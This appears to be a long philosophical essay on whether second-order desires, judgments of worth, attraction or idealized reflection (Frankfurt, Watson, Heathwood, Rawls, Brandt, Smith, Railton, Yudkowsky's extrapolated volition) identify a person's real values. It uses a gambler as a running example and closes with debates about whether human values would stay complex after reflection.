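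We could avoid this conclusion by assuming that the preference itself makes him worse off. If wanting to bet makes him restless and ashamed, and we subtract 3 for that, he is left with 5 − 3 = 2 and would do better to prefer staying in. But this is not a reason against betting. He dislikes the wanting, as he might dislike an itch, and would gladly keep betting if he could do it without the restlessness.

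He might also prefer an evening of betting to an evening at home, but prefer a year at home to a year of betting. He then has good reason to want to be rid of the urge. But that reason comes from his preference between the two years, which a helper could learn without asking about his second-order desires.

Frankfurt's defenders can reply that the unwilling addict doesn't prefer the drug, in the sense of ranking it higher, even though his craving moves him to take it. This seems a fair description of many addicts. But if the ranking is neither what moves a person nor a further desire about what moves him, we need to know what it is.

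### Judgments of worth

For Watson, the ranking is a judgment about what is worth doing or having. His essay *Free Agency* (1975) identifies a person's values with the ends and principles he would say make up a good and defensible life, if he were calm and not deceiving himself. A person can desire something without judging it worthwhile. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, yet give the drowning no value at all, not even a small value outweighed by her love for the child.

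This account does not require desires about desires. Watson points out that people deciding what to do usually ask which action is most worth taking, and rarely ask which desire they want to act on. When they do want one desire to prevail, it is normally because they have already judged that its object is worth more.

He compares two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that a celibate life will be the most fulfilling, though he thinks sex has some value and regards giving it up as a loss. The other believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in giving up sex. Both men want their sexual desires not to move them, so Frankfurt's test treats them alike, even though sex has value for only one of them.

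The same difference matters to anyone trying to help the bettor. He may block the site because he thinks betting is worthless, or because he can't afford it. Either way, he hopes on Monday that the urge won't move him on Thursday. A play-money game that he enjoyed just as much would be a good substitute if he blocked the site because of the cost, but a waste of time if he thinks betting is worthless. A utility function has to record how much each thing is worth, and Watson allows that someone may value something a little while desiring it far more strongly than that value warrants.

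He also thinks people can value ordinary things. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules kept them fed and free of hunger. So the bettor might judge that both the thrill of a bet and the taste for it are worth having.

But disapproval may come from habit. Watson describes someone who was brought up to think that people should never divorce, and who still feels an aversion to divorce after concluding that there is no reason to stay married. That aversion isn't one of the person's values, even though it comes with guilt and moral language. If the bettor's parents taught him that gambling was a sin, some of his feeling on Monday could also come from habit.

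A person may also judge something good without wanting to pursue it. Watson says that valuing something partly consists in wanting it, so if a supposed value never inclined a person to act, we should doubt that he held it. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses Michael Stocker's observation that people in despair, or merely tired or ill, can see clearly what would be good and have no desire to pursue it. Smith answers that something has interfered with the normal connection between judging and wanting, so we can still credit a depressed man with caring about his children. It is harder to say whether the bettor values evenings at home if he praises them but almost never spends one there.

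The man's judgment on Thursday remains a problem too. Watson notes that some desires change a person's judgment while they last, so that he sincerely calls the thing worth having and later takes it back. Watson goes by what a person judges in a cool moment, which here means the man's judgment on Monday, but he admits that such desires make a person's values hard to identify. In his introduction to *Free Will*, he also concedes that neither Frankfurt's account nor his own deals with indoctrination. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, for example, approve of their desires because the state has conditioned them to. If years of advertising by a betting firm persuaded the man that a good life includes a bet every night, both accounts would count betting among his values.

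### When the impulse is better than the principle

The view that a desire is part of my values only if I want to have it looks most attractive in cases where someone wants to be sober and disowns a craving for a drug. Knobe (2024) begins *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* with such a case. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving is no part of her true self. Knobe argues that her second-order desire, the wish not to crave heroin, isn't what matters here. People might be influenced instead by their own view that heroin is bad for her.

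The philosopher Nomy Arpaly emphasizes a case in which the principle a person endorses is the bad one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck's society has taught him that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he believes it. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim, then blames himself for being weak.

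Like the unwilling addict, Huck acts on one desire but thinks he ought to have acted on the other. Under Frankfurt's test, his sympathy for Jim would therefore not count as one of his values, but his respect for slave-owners' property would. Watson's test would probably give the same result, since Huck's considered judgment is that he should have given Jim up. A helper loyal to Huck's values, as either test defines them, would help him send Jim back.

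Arpaly argues, most fully in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), that Huck deserves credit for not turning Jim in. He holds back because he has come to know Jim as a person, although he has no theory that would tell him this is a good reason. On her view, people can respond to good reasons without recognizing them as such, and their considered judgment may be what is mistaken.

Someone who accepts the endorsement test could reply that a person's values needn't be virtues. Huck may have bad values and a kind impulse that conflicts with them. But his kindness is more than a passing impulse. It grew out of living alongside Jim, and it affects what he notices and what he can bring himself to do. It is hard to see why a belief he picked up from his neighbours should be more truly his. A defender of the test could also say that Huck would abandon the belief if he thought more clearly. That may well be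 true, but it changes the test from what he endorses to what he would endorse after reflection.

The bettor's impulses could likewise respond to something his principles leave out. Suppose he makes most of his Thursday bets for small sums while on the phone to his brother, and the two hardly talk otherwise. On Monday he thinks only of money and self-control and resolves to give up betting, but he could be wrong then about what he cares about.

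### Which part of the mind deserves sympathy?

Alexander and Caplan's disagreement about drinkers is partly about endorsement. In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, Alexander says that the cynic and his opponent agree on the facts but disagree about which part of the drinker deserves sympathy, the part that drinks or the part that regrets it.

They agree on the facts only if the drinker's regret is sincere. If he is knowingly lying about wanting to stop, offering him a painless cure in private could expose him. But once the cynic grants that the drinker believes what he says, watching him longer won't help decide between the theories.

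Alexander's other example is a rich woman who belongs to several environmental organizations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but who drives a large car and is usually too lazy to sort her rubbish for recycling. A cynic would infer that she cares more about comfort than the environment, and might oppose the taxes on her behalf. Someone who sides with her conscious mind could see the taxes as helping her do what she believes in. Alexander isn't surprised that economists tend to be cynics, since the preferences people act on determine what they buy.

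Alexander himself preferred the conscious mind because it can reason and has moral concerns. Robin Hanson, an economist who suspects that much of what people profess is for show, objected that Alexander was biased against the unconscious mind and that the fair course was to negotiate a compromise between the two. Huck Finn's case supports Hanson here, because the part of Huck that didn't reason had the better moral sense.

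Alexander later answered that there is nobody to negotiate with. If he is on a diet and sees a cookie, he feels an urge to eat it. But he would feel no urge to press a button that teleported a cookie from a shop into his stomach, and he would happily press one that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, but would refuse to press one that removed the ambition, because then he would never become an astronaut. Alexander infers that the boy has a preference, while the dieter has only an urge.

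This is a useful test, and it fits Frankfurt's willing addict, who would fight to keep his craving. But its results don't always match what a person consciously endorses. One reader pointed out that people who want heroin devise new ways to get it, which looks more like pursuing a goal than reacting to a cookie. Another said he hated procrastinating but avoided trying techniques to stop because he feared they might work. The bettor would presumably press the button on Monday. If he refused on Thursday and went out of his way to keep the urge, it would be hard to dismiss betting as a reflex.

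### Desires that attract, whether or not the person approves

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) defends the theory that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. He counts the desires they actually have, including those they don't approve of, but only if they are genuinely attracted to the object. People also "want" things in a merely behavioural sense, when they are disposed to try to get them for some reason or other, and he thinks that satisfying these wants does a person no good in itself.

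Heathwood needs the distinction because of cases like Derek Parfit's, in which Parfit injects you with an addictive drug and you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose gives no pleasure, and the desire isn't painful unless you go without for an hour. Parfit promises you a lifetime's supply. You will now satisfy one more strong desire every day, yet it seems absurd to say that Parfit has made your life better. Quinn's man, who turns on radios for no reason, raises the same difficulty. Heathwood proposes that neither the addict nor the radio man gains anything, because their desires move them to act without making the object appealing.

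Parfit suggested counting only what people want for their lives as a whole, and presumably few people would want a life with the daily injections. This is close to requiring endorsement, and it would give the bettor's wish for a life without gambling priority over his urge to gamble on Thursday. Heathwood objects that someone may, out of conscience, want a life that is worse for him. In his example, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers, which is the outcome he most wants but hardly the best one for him.

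People can approve of a choice without benefiting from it, even when the sacrifice is small. Suppose you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full so that your friend will take it. You approve of what you did and would do it again, but Heathwood says that you gave up something good for yourself. His theory is therefore a limited guide to your values, because you evidently valued your friend's having the slice. A helper would need to count that desire to act on everything you care about, but not to promote only your welfare.

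Heathwood reverses Frankfurt's verdict most sharply in the case of a smoker who gives up cigarettes and spends a miserable month resisting intense cravings. At every moment he wants most of all not to smoke, and he succeeds. He then dies of an unrelated aneurysm before quitting could do him any good, so he would have been better off smoking. Heathwood therefore excludes the desire to quit, even though the smoker approved of it.

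Someone could object that the smoker was also attracted to something, such as health or the thought of being free of the habit. Real cravings also often make their objects look appealing, even when the person gets little enjoyment from them afterwards, so a test based on attraction may count more addictions as values than Parfit's colourless example suggests.

If the site genuinely appeals to the bettor on Thursday, then by Heathwood's standard an evening there does him some good, whatever he thinks of it on Monday. He may still be better off with the site blocked, since losing the rent would deprive him of other things that appeal to him, such as a holiday or a quiet month. If he opens the site the way Quinn's man turns on radios, without finding it appealing, the evening does him no good at all, though someone watching him might not be able to tell the difference.

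## What would reflection discard, and by which steps?

Some of the trouble with endorsement seems to go away if we ask what a person would approve of after thinking it through. Huck Finn would presumably stop believing that Jim is somebody's property, and the bettor might reach the same view on Monday and Thursday. But thinking it through could mean learning more facts, waiting until one is calm, making one's desires agree with each other, or asking what sort of person one wants to be. A craving might survive some of these steps and not others, so whether it counts as a value may depend on which steps a theory includes.

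### Adjusting cases and principles

The political philosopher John Rawls set out the best-known procedure, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

Rawls starts by keeping only considered judgments, which a person makes without hesitation when he is reasonably well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain or lose by the answer. The person then looks for general principles that account for these judgments. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, he can change either one, and he goes back and forth until they agree. For example, someone who thinks that people must always keep their promises, and also that he may miss a lunch appointment to help an injured stranger, has to qualify the principle or change his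 mind about the lunch. Even a person's firmest convictions are "provisional fixed points", which he may later revise.

In a narrow version of reflective equilibrium, a person makes only small corrections to the opinions they started with. Rawls preferred a wide version, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant psychology or economics. This can change the person's views completely.

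Writers use "reflective equilibrium" for two results of this process. Many philosophers mean a provisional agreement among a person's present views, which a new example might upset. Others mean the final state the person would reach after considering every possible argument. Rawls described something like this final state as an ideal but doubted that anyone could reach it.

The bettor could reach a provisional equilibrium in an evening, and a helper could learn about it by talking to him. Nobody can observe the final equilibrium, so a helper who relied on it would have to predict where the bettor's thinking would end, if it ended at all.

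### From moral judgments to desires

Rawls's filter suits his question, which is what is just, because a judge, for instance, shouldn't profit from the verdict. But if we apply the same condition to what a man values, it excludes everything, because he stands to gain or lose by any decision about his own evenings. The condition about being upset is also a problem, because it rules out both his view on Thursday, if the odds have excited him, and his view on Monday, if he has just seen his bank balance and feels wretched. Perhaps we should ask him when he is calm.

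Leaving out hesitant judgments can also remove ones that might correct a person's more confident judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who still sees some appeal in liberty and equality, though he has little confidence in those judgments. The filter would remove them and keep his prejudices. Similarly, the bettor may be certain on Monday that betting is stupid and only dimly aware that he would miss the phone calls with his brother.

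An alternative is to include every opinion in the reflection. David Lewis took this view of philosophy in general, and added that a person hasn't reached equilibrium if their official theory conflicts with what they can't help thinking when they aren't doing philosophy. By that standard, a man who condemns betting on Monday but can't help seeing the point of it on Thursday hasn't reached equilibrium.

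We also need a reason to think the method works for desires at all. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that it is legitimate only where something about the subject makes people's judgments a good guide. Grammar is his clearest case, because a language works only if its speakers know how to use it. A linguist can therefore safely start from speakers' sense of which sentences sound right, and occasionally overrule that sense. Rawls's own use of the method has a similar justification, because political institutions tend to collapse if citizens find them unreasonable. Millgram thinks the method has been unsuccessful when applied to moral theory in general.

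A person's judgments about his own values seem to have some authority, since it would be strange for him to value something that no amount of thought could bring him to see as worth having. But this doesn't show that his desires ought to form a system. Speakers of English need shared rules, but a person can like both poker and solitude without any principle that covers them both.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, argues that the pressure to make moral principles more general, coherent and unified also applies to desires. Some philosophers hold that stating a basic moral principle expresses a desire rather than a belief. They accept that people should revise such principles in this way, so they have to accept that people should revise the desires too. Smith rejects their account of moral judgment but agrees that desires are subject to this pressure. He also holds that when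 an argument changes someone's mind about what is desirable, coherence requires their desires to change to match.

Derek Parfit criticized this use of coherence. Smith replies that Parfit shows, at best, that some desires are exempt from the pressure to cohere. This is a large exception for our purposes, because it would most obviously include bodily cravings and simple tastes, such as a liking for pistachio ice cream, which we wouldn't criticize for being too specific.

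### Bob's two sentences

Alexander applies the method to tendencies of every kind. In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, he supposes that somebody confronts Bob with his two answers, ten years for the homeless thief and five for the hedge fund manager. Bob might say that poor people really do deserve harsher sentences, in which case the tendency survives. More likely, he admits that he was prejudiced and gives new figures that punish the bigger theft more. Alexander's explanation is that Bob also has tendencies towards consistency, fairness and compassion, and he corrects his reaction to the homeless man because he endorses these tendencies more strongly.

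This makes endorsement the deciding step. Consistency matters because it brings the conflict to Bob's attention, but Alexander treats it as one more tendency, which others could outweigh. He considers the standard argument that inconsistent people can be made to lose money. Someone who thinks a coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads and also a two-thirds chance of landing tails should be willing to take two bets. The first wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails, and the second wins $1 on tails and loses $2 on heads. If he takes both, he loses a dollar however the coin lands. But Alexander observes that such a person may just refuse to bet, and then he loses no money by being inconsistent.

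The bettor is easier to exploit. If a company charged £1 to block the site and £1 to unblock it, he would pay £2 a week and end each week where he started. This gives him a good reason to settle on one policy, but not to choose Monday's over Thursday's.

The wish to be consistent can also lead someone to give up a distinction he had reasons for. One reader of the essay said he pictured the homeless man using violence, perhaps pointing a gun at a cashier, and the hedge fund manager sitting at a spreadsheet. If Bob did the same, part of the difference between his sentences for the two men came from a reasonable belief that violent crime is worse. He would do better to spell out that belief than to conclude that he was simply prejudiced.

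Alexander concludes that a tendency in equilibrium is "about as close to a preference as you're going to get". Wei Dai's man with the slapping reflex is a problem for this, because his reflex persists after he has rejected it. Wei Dai also asked why Alexander wrote about tendencies when philosophers usually write about intuitions or considered judgments. Alexander answered that he had no particular agenda, but that to him "intuition" implies a belief and "tendency" an action, and he wasn't sure that beliefs were involved.

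His answer doesn't cover the reflex, but his later test would. It asks whether the person would press a button that removes an urge. If reflection keeps only the tendencies for which the person would refuse to press the button, it discards the slapping and any tic the person dislikes. Whether it discards the urge to bet still depends on the day we ask.

### Repeated exposure to the facts

The moral philosopher Richard Brandt objected to Rawls's starting point because a person may feel very confident about a moral judgment that has no credibility, and agreeing with other doubtful judgments doesn't make it credible. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he tried to criticize desires using only facts and logic.

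In Brandt's procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person tests a desire by repeatedly bringing relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. He counts the desire as irrational if this would extinguish it and as rational otherwise. His targets included desires and aversions acquired through false beliefs or from one untypical experience. For example, someone bitten by a dog as a child may fear all dogs. Telling her once that most dogs are harmless won't help much, but repeatedly picturing harmless dogs, especially when a dog is approaching, might reduce her fear.

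Suppose the bettor stakes £40 an evening on 24 evenings a month, and the bookmaker keeps 5% of what he stakes, so he loses £48 a month on average. If he bets because he thinks he has a winning system, picturing that figure every time he reaches for his phone could end the habit, since his desire depends on a false belief. If he bets for the excitement, he may decide that £48 is a fair price for a month of it. If he is addicted, he may know the figure and bet anyway, as smokers go on smoking after years of reading the warnings on the packet.

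Information therefore often fails to remove an addiction. Repeating it may not weaken a craving and could strengthen it, since reading about a good cup of coffee can make people want one. If the bettor's craving outlasted the treatment, Brandt would have to call it rational, however much the man hated it.

Vivid facts can also destroy desires that nobody would call mistaken. A woman who loves travelling might lose the taste for it after watching enough real footage of plane crashes. She could watch safe landings as well, but then someone has to decide how much of each she should see. Brandt wanted to avoid relying on anyone's judgment about which desires are good, so he can't choose the mixture that gives the result we like.

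Lewis also relied on vividness. In his theory, conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. But the person then asks whether he desires to desire it, so an addict who still craved the drug after imagining everything could turn out not to value it, because he might not want to crave it.

### A coherent set of desires

Smith requires coherence as well as information. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he proposed that what we have reason to do depends on what we would desire if our desires were immune to reasoned criticism. The ideal person knows which means lead to which ends, and his desires for things in themselves are suitably general and form part of a set that is as coherent and unified as possible. Adapting a suggestion from Bernard Williams, Smith adds that if imagining some state of affairs pleases a person because of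 what it is like in itself, he should be disposed to bring it about when he believes he can.

The bettor wants to bet on Thursday. He also wants to pay the rent, sleep properly, spend time with his children and have his wife believe what he tells her. A wish to bet whenever the odds look good conflicts with most of these, so dropping it would make his desires more coherent. But another man's friends, reading and holidays might all revolve around racing, and his occasional wish to give up betting would then be the one to drop. Making desires more coherent means keeping those that a person's other desires support, and these may include an addiction that has gone on long enough.

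The suggestion about imagination doesn't settle the matter either. If the bettor enjoys imagining a quiet evening at home, he should be moved to have one, but he may enjoy imagining a winning bet just as much.

Smith accepts that making desires coherent still leaves people wanting very different things. In the book he therefore added that everyone whose desires were immune to criticism would have to want the same things, though he now thinks his argument for expecting this agreement fails. Personal tastes might still count even if people did agree, because he expected the shared desires to include something like a desire to satisfy whatever desires one happens to have. A liking for racing would then matter because someone had it, and so would a craving, unless an earlier step had removed it.

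Smith's reply to Stocker, in the symposium with Lewis, treats despair and tiredness as failures of rationality, partly because they also interfere with ordinary inferences. This suggests a way to test whether the bettor needs to be calm when he reflects. If seeing the odds makes him worse at arithmetic as well as keener to bet, we have some reason to distrust his opinion on Thursday, whether or not we already dislike it. If he reasons as well as ever, his excitement may just be what enjoying a bet feels like.

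### An adviser who knows everything

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and needs clear fluids, and that milk would be hard to digest. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to be in Lonnie's position, rather than on what Lonnie-Plus feels like drinking.

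An improved version of the bettor might be able to place a small bet and stop, but he would know that the actual man can't, so he would want the man to block the site permanently and turn down dinner at the casino. Like Lonnie's dehydration, the man's proneness to addiction is a fact about his condition that affects the advice, but the advice never aims to promote it.

Railton's procedure may not discard the pleasure of betting. It improves the adviser's knowledge and reasoning but otherwise starts from the man's own motives. If the adviser knows exactly what an evening of betting is like and still finds it attractive, he will count that in its favour. In the earlier casino example, valuing a night of betting at +15 was enough to make the dinner worth accepting. A better-informed adviser could correct the estimated 30% chance of drifting to the tables, or the estimate of what losing the rent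 would do to the family, but he might well keep the +15. So the adviser can recommend blocking the site without showing that the man places no value on betting.

A quick temper, like that of Smith's angry squash player, works in much the same way. Besides planning around the temper, an adviser can tell the player if his anger rests on a mistake, such as wrongly thinking his opponent cheated. Correcting the mistake might remove his wish to hit the opponent this time but leave him just as likely to lose his temper next week.

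If a man likes spontaneity, someone who knew everything would also serve him better as an adviser than as an example. Someone who knew everything would already know how Saturday would turn out, so he could hardly enjoy leaving it to chance, and anyone who copied him would lose that pleasure too. But as an adviser, he can see that the actual man likes not having a plan and suggest leaving Saturday free.

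### Knowing more, thinking faster and being better

Yudkowsky (2004) combined most of these steps in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that an extremely powerful AI should have the goal of acting on what humankind would wish under improved conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, explain that people's present desires might be a bad target for such a machine because those desires are inconsistent. It might be easier for the machine to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground than to satisfy the desires they have now. Muehlhauser and Helm also recommend looking to people's idealized preferences.

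Yudkowsky's formula is about humanity as a whole, but he explains much of it using one man, Fred. The clause "knew more" covers factual mistakes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. In the same sense, a man who bets only because he wrongly believes he will make money doesn't want to bet. As with Brandt, this clause has no effect on someone who bets for excitement.

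"Thought faster" covers what a person would work out with more time to think. Yudkowsky imagines someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana, who would see after another week that three ropes and a teddy bear were enough. After another week, the bettor might realize that he can ring his brother without placing a bet. He would then have one less reason to bet and could still talk to his brother.

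The next clause is about what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. If we could look into Fred's mind, we would find that he hates Steve and made up the justification afterwards. We would also find that Fred thinks hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. If his hatred diminished, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

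This argument relies mostly on Fred's wish about the sort of person he should be, so it again uses endorsement as a test. But Yudkowsky also considers whether the wish would survive learning more. He supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even though Fred would eventually learn that there are no celestial beings. The bettor's wish to be free of his urge should have to pass the same test. He might lose this wish after thinking about it if he has it only because his parents told him that gambling is a sin, but he probably wouldn't if he has it because he wants to be a more reliable father.

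Yudkowsky also imagines people having "grown up farther together", because he doesn't want to work out what someone would decide alone. He hopes that living and arguing with others would make people nicer. Whether the bettor changed his mind about gambling might depend on whether he spent ten more years with his wife and children or with his betting friends. Yudkowsky allows some social influences to be left out as not worth following, but this again depends on what people would approve of.

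Approval is most explicit in the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". It means that before working out what Fred wants, we should find out whether he would want a particular desire to count. If the bettor would not want his craving to count, we leave it out of the calculation, however strong it is. The remaining clauses cover how to combine different people's wishes and how to let the procedure revise itself.

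A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, supposes that people know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or are better able to modify themselves. Wei Dai's man could then remove his reflex, and the bettor could remove his urge. We would judge what they valued partly by whether they did so, and Frankfurt's willing addict would presumably keep his craving.

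Yudkowsky also considered how the answer might be unclear, using terms he called ad hoc. A person's volition has "spread" if it is unpredictable, and "muddle" if it contradicts itself. The bettor's volition is muddled if he complains both when the site is blocked and when it isn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now.

How much the bettor would have to change before agreeing limits what his wife may do on his behalf. Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life people shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because they are bad at predicting what someone would come to want and too fond of interfering. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer. So the bettor's wife can reasonably arrange a block if he would agree to it as soon as he saw his losses added up, but not on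 the grounds that he would agree after ten years of moral growth.

Yudkowsky would also give our distant future selves more power to prevent things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks we should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake. Similarly, a helper could give some weight to the regret that a wiser version of the bettor would feel about the rent, and much less to his enthusiasm for the oboe.

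### The procedures on four traits

Suppose one person has a tic he dislikes. A second has a gambling addiction, knows the harm it does him, and most mornings wishes he were rid of it. A third has a quick temper that he regrets once he has calmed down. A fourth has a taste for spontaneity. He likes to decide things at the last minute and is content to be this way. In the table, "in" means that the trait, or the desire it produces, counts among the person's values, and "out" means that it doesn't.

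| Procedure | What does the discarding | Tic | Gambling addiction | Quick temper | Taste for spontaneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's method, extended to desires | Calm, then coherence | Out, since no considered judgment supports it | Out if his calm judgments agree in condemning betting | Out, since angry judgments fail the filter | In, though calm judgments may understate its appeal |
| Alexander's equilibrium among tendencies | Self-approval | Out, if we ask what he would remove if he could | Out if he would remove the urge | Out if he would remove the temper | In |
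| Brandt's exposure to facts | Information | May persist, but isn't a desire for anything | In if the craving survives the facts | Anger based on a mistake goes, and other anger may stay | In, unless the facts put him off |
| Smith's coherent set of desires | Coherence, with information | Out, since it isn't a desire for anything | Out if his other desires oppose it, in if his life revolves around it | Out if it conflicts with most of what he wants | In |
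| Railton's adviser | Information | A circumstance to plan around | The proneness is a circumstance, but the pleasure of betting may be in | A circumstance to plan around | In |
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | Self-approval, with information | Out | Out if his wish to be rid of it would last | Out if his wish to be calmer would last | In, unless he would come to wish he were more orderly |

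## Would reflection give one answer, and how much complexity would survive it?

Several of those verdicts depend on what a person would want after reflection. The bettor's urge, for example, doesn't count as a value if his wish to be rid of it would last. This helps only if reflection would lead him to a definite answer. Even then, he might end up with about as many values as he has now, or with just one or two. The 2011 discussion in which Wei Dai raised the problem of quirks was mostly about how many values would remain.

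### From many drives to many values

The participants were arguing on LessWrong about the complexity-of-value thesis. The forum's page *Complexity of Value* defines this as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short program could write them out. The page quotes the philosopher William Frankena's open-ended list of things that many people seem to want for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

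Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the usual explanation, which is evolutionary. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, but it did this by giving them separate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and love of their children. These drives operate whether or not anyone is thinking about descendants, so we have no reason to expect them to reduce to a single goal.

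According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, some philosophers, called monists, believe in a single ultimate value, such as happiness, and regard friendship and knowledge as valuable only because they contribute to it. Arbital's *Complexity of value* suggests testing such claims by looking for a better means to the supposed end. If someone values his friends only for the pleasure they give him, he should be glad to exchange them for a pill that gives him more. Most people would refuse, which suggests that they value friendship for its own sake.

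In *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, Wei Dai accepted that people's apparent values are complex. But he argued that if our actual values are the ones we would endorse in reflective equilibrium, as Alexander had just proposed, most of our apparent values could be mere behaviour that we would discard after enough thought. Evolution may explain why we have so many drives, but not how many we would keep. Arbital accepts that nobody can establish for certain that value is complex without first settling what makes something a value.

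Wei Dai later decided that "keep" and "discard" were the wrong words. On this view of values, people have to construct their preferences from their intuitions, so they need a reason to include something rather than a reason to discard it. A trait with no good argument for or against it is therefore left out, whereas it would stay if people needed a reason to discard it.

### Are simple values unlikely to begin with?

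Wei Dai gave his examples of cursing and gambling in response to Vladimir Nesov's point about accidental detail in human brains. Nesov thought Wei Dai had started out by treating simplicity as too likely. Only a few possible sets of values are simple, and he compared expecting humans to have one of them to expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and arrange itself on a regular grid. He replied to the examples that he was describing what we should assume before seeing any evidence, and that it would take strong evidence to conclude that human values are simple.

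We can put rough numbers on Nesov's point by writing each possible set of values as a string of ones and zeros. About two million strings have 20 digits or fewer, while about 10^30 have exactly 100. If we had no idea which string described a person, we would think it very unlikely to be a short one.

Someone in the discussion asked why simplicity should be rare, given that much of mathematics is simple. Nesov answered that until we know what the simple values are, our knowledge of them remains complicated, and that knowledge is all we have to work with. But the possibility still affects what is worth trying, because a person who thinks the answer may be simple can hope to find it in a few decades and write it down directly, without an elaborate procedure such as extrapolated volition.

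Nesov's comparison with air leaves out the effect of reflection, and Wei Dai was asking about desires after reflection. The molecules in water vapour don't sit on a grid either, but they do once the water freezes, and reflection might order desires in a similar way. Nesov could reply that people reflect with the same untidy brains, so we should expect untidy results. That may be right, but counting the possible sets of values doesn't support it, because it is a claim about how people reflect.

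Whether people expect values to be simple also depends on what they think values are. A commenter on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* pointed out that if value depends on what humans are like, it can inherit their complexity. If there are moral facts that don't depend on us, the usual preference for simple theories is a reason to expect simple values. He cited a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that there are such facts, and 27.7% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. But the survey was about morality, and someone could believe that moral facts are simple while thinking that what the bettor wants from his evenings is complicated.

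### Values that defend themselves

Another participant in Wei Dai's discussion gave a better reason to expect complexity to survive, which is that many values are self-defending. People who hold such a value will use it when deciding whether to give it up. The participant's examples were the protection of loved ones and the desire for varied experiences. A father offered a pill that would end his love for his children will think about what would happen to them and refuse it.

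One objection is that many beliefs also lead people to reject challenges to them, and that this is little reason to keep those beliefs. A man who thinks all doctors are lying to him can dismiss any doctor who says otherwise, but that doesn't make his belief any truer. Similarly, Frankfurt's willing addict would refuse a cure. If a desire makes a person resist losing it, we can predict that it will last, but we haven't shown that it ought to. The prediction is enough, however, for anyone who defines values as whatever survives reflection.

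A person can lose a tic without giving up anything he cares about, so he has no reason to defend it. The same is true of how easily he becomes addicted. Reflection could therefore remove everything on Wei Dai's list and still leave most of what is on Frankena's.

Hedonism, the view that only pleasure has value, is also more complicated than it looks. Its supporters have to decide whether two identical minds enjoying the same thing count twice, and whether to add people's pleasures together or average them. The participant who brought up self-defending values thought valuing love and variety was not much more arbitrary than a hedonism detailed enough to answer such questions.

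### Same desires, different lists

The commenter cousin_it pointed out that if people reach equilibrium by repeatedly modifying themselves, the result will depend heavily on where they start. He would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Wei Dai would begin by weakening his own. Wei Dai agreed that they could diverge, and added that thinking alone might be enough to cause this if they had different intuitions about how to settle conflicts.

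For example, suppose two sisters, Anna and Ruth, have the same four desires at the same strengths. Each keeps the combination with the highest score, which is the total strength of the desires she keeps minus a penalty for each clash that remains. Anna hates inconsistency, so her penalty is 6 per clash, while Ruth is more attached to what she already wants and has a penalty of 1.

| Desire | Strength | Clashes with | Anna | Ruth |
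|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating everyone alike | 7 | Putting her own children first | Keeps | Keeps |
| Putting her own children first | 5 | Treating everyone alike | Drops | Keeps |
| Avoiding danger | 4 | Seeking thrills | Keeps | Keeps |
| Seeking thrills | 2 | Avoiding danger | Drops | Keeps |

If Anna keeps both of the first two desires, they contribute 7 + 5 − 6 = 6. She does better keeping only the first, which contributes 7. If Ruth keeps both, they contribute 7 + 5 − 1 = 11. In general, each sister drops the weaker of two clashing desires when its strength is less than her penalty.

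Neither sister is wrong about any fact, and each would approve of how she reached her own list. They could argue about the right penalty, but they would probably also disagree about how to settle that.

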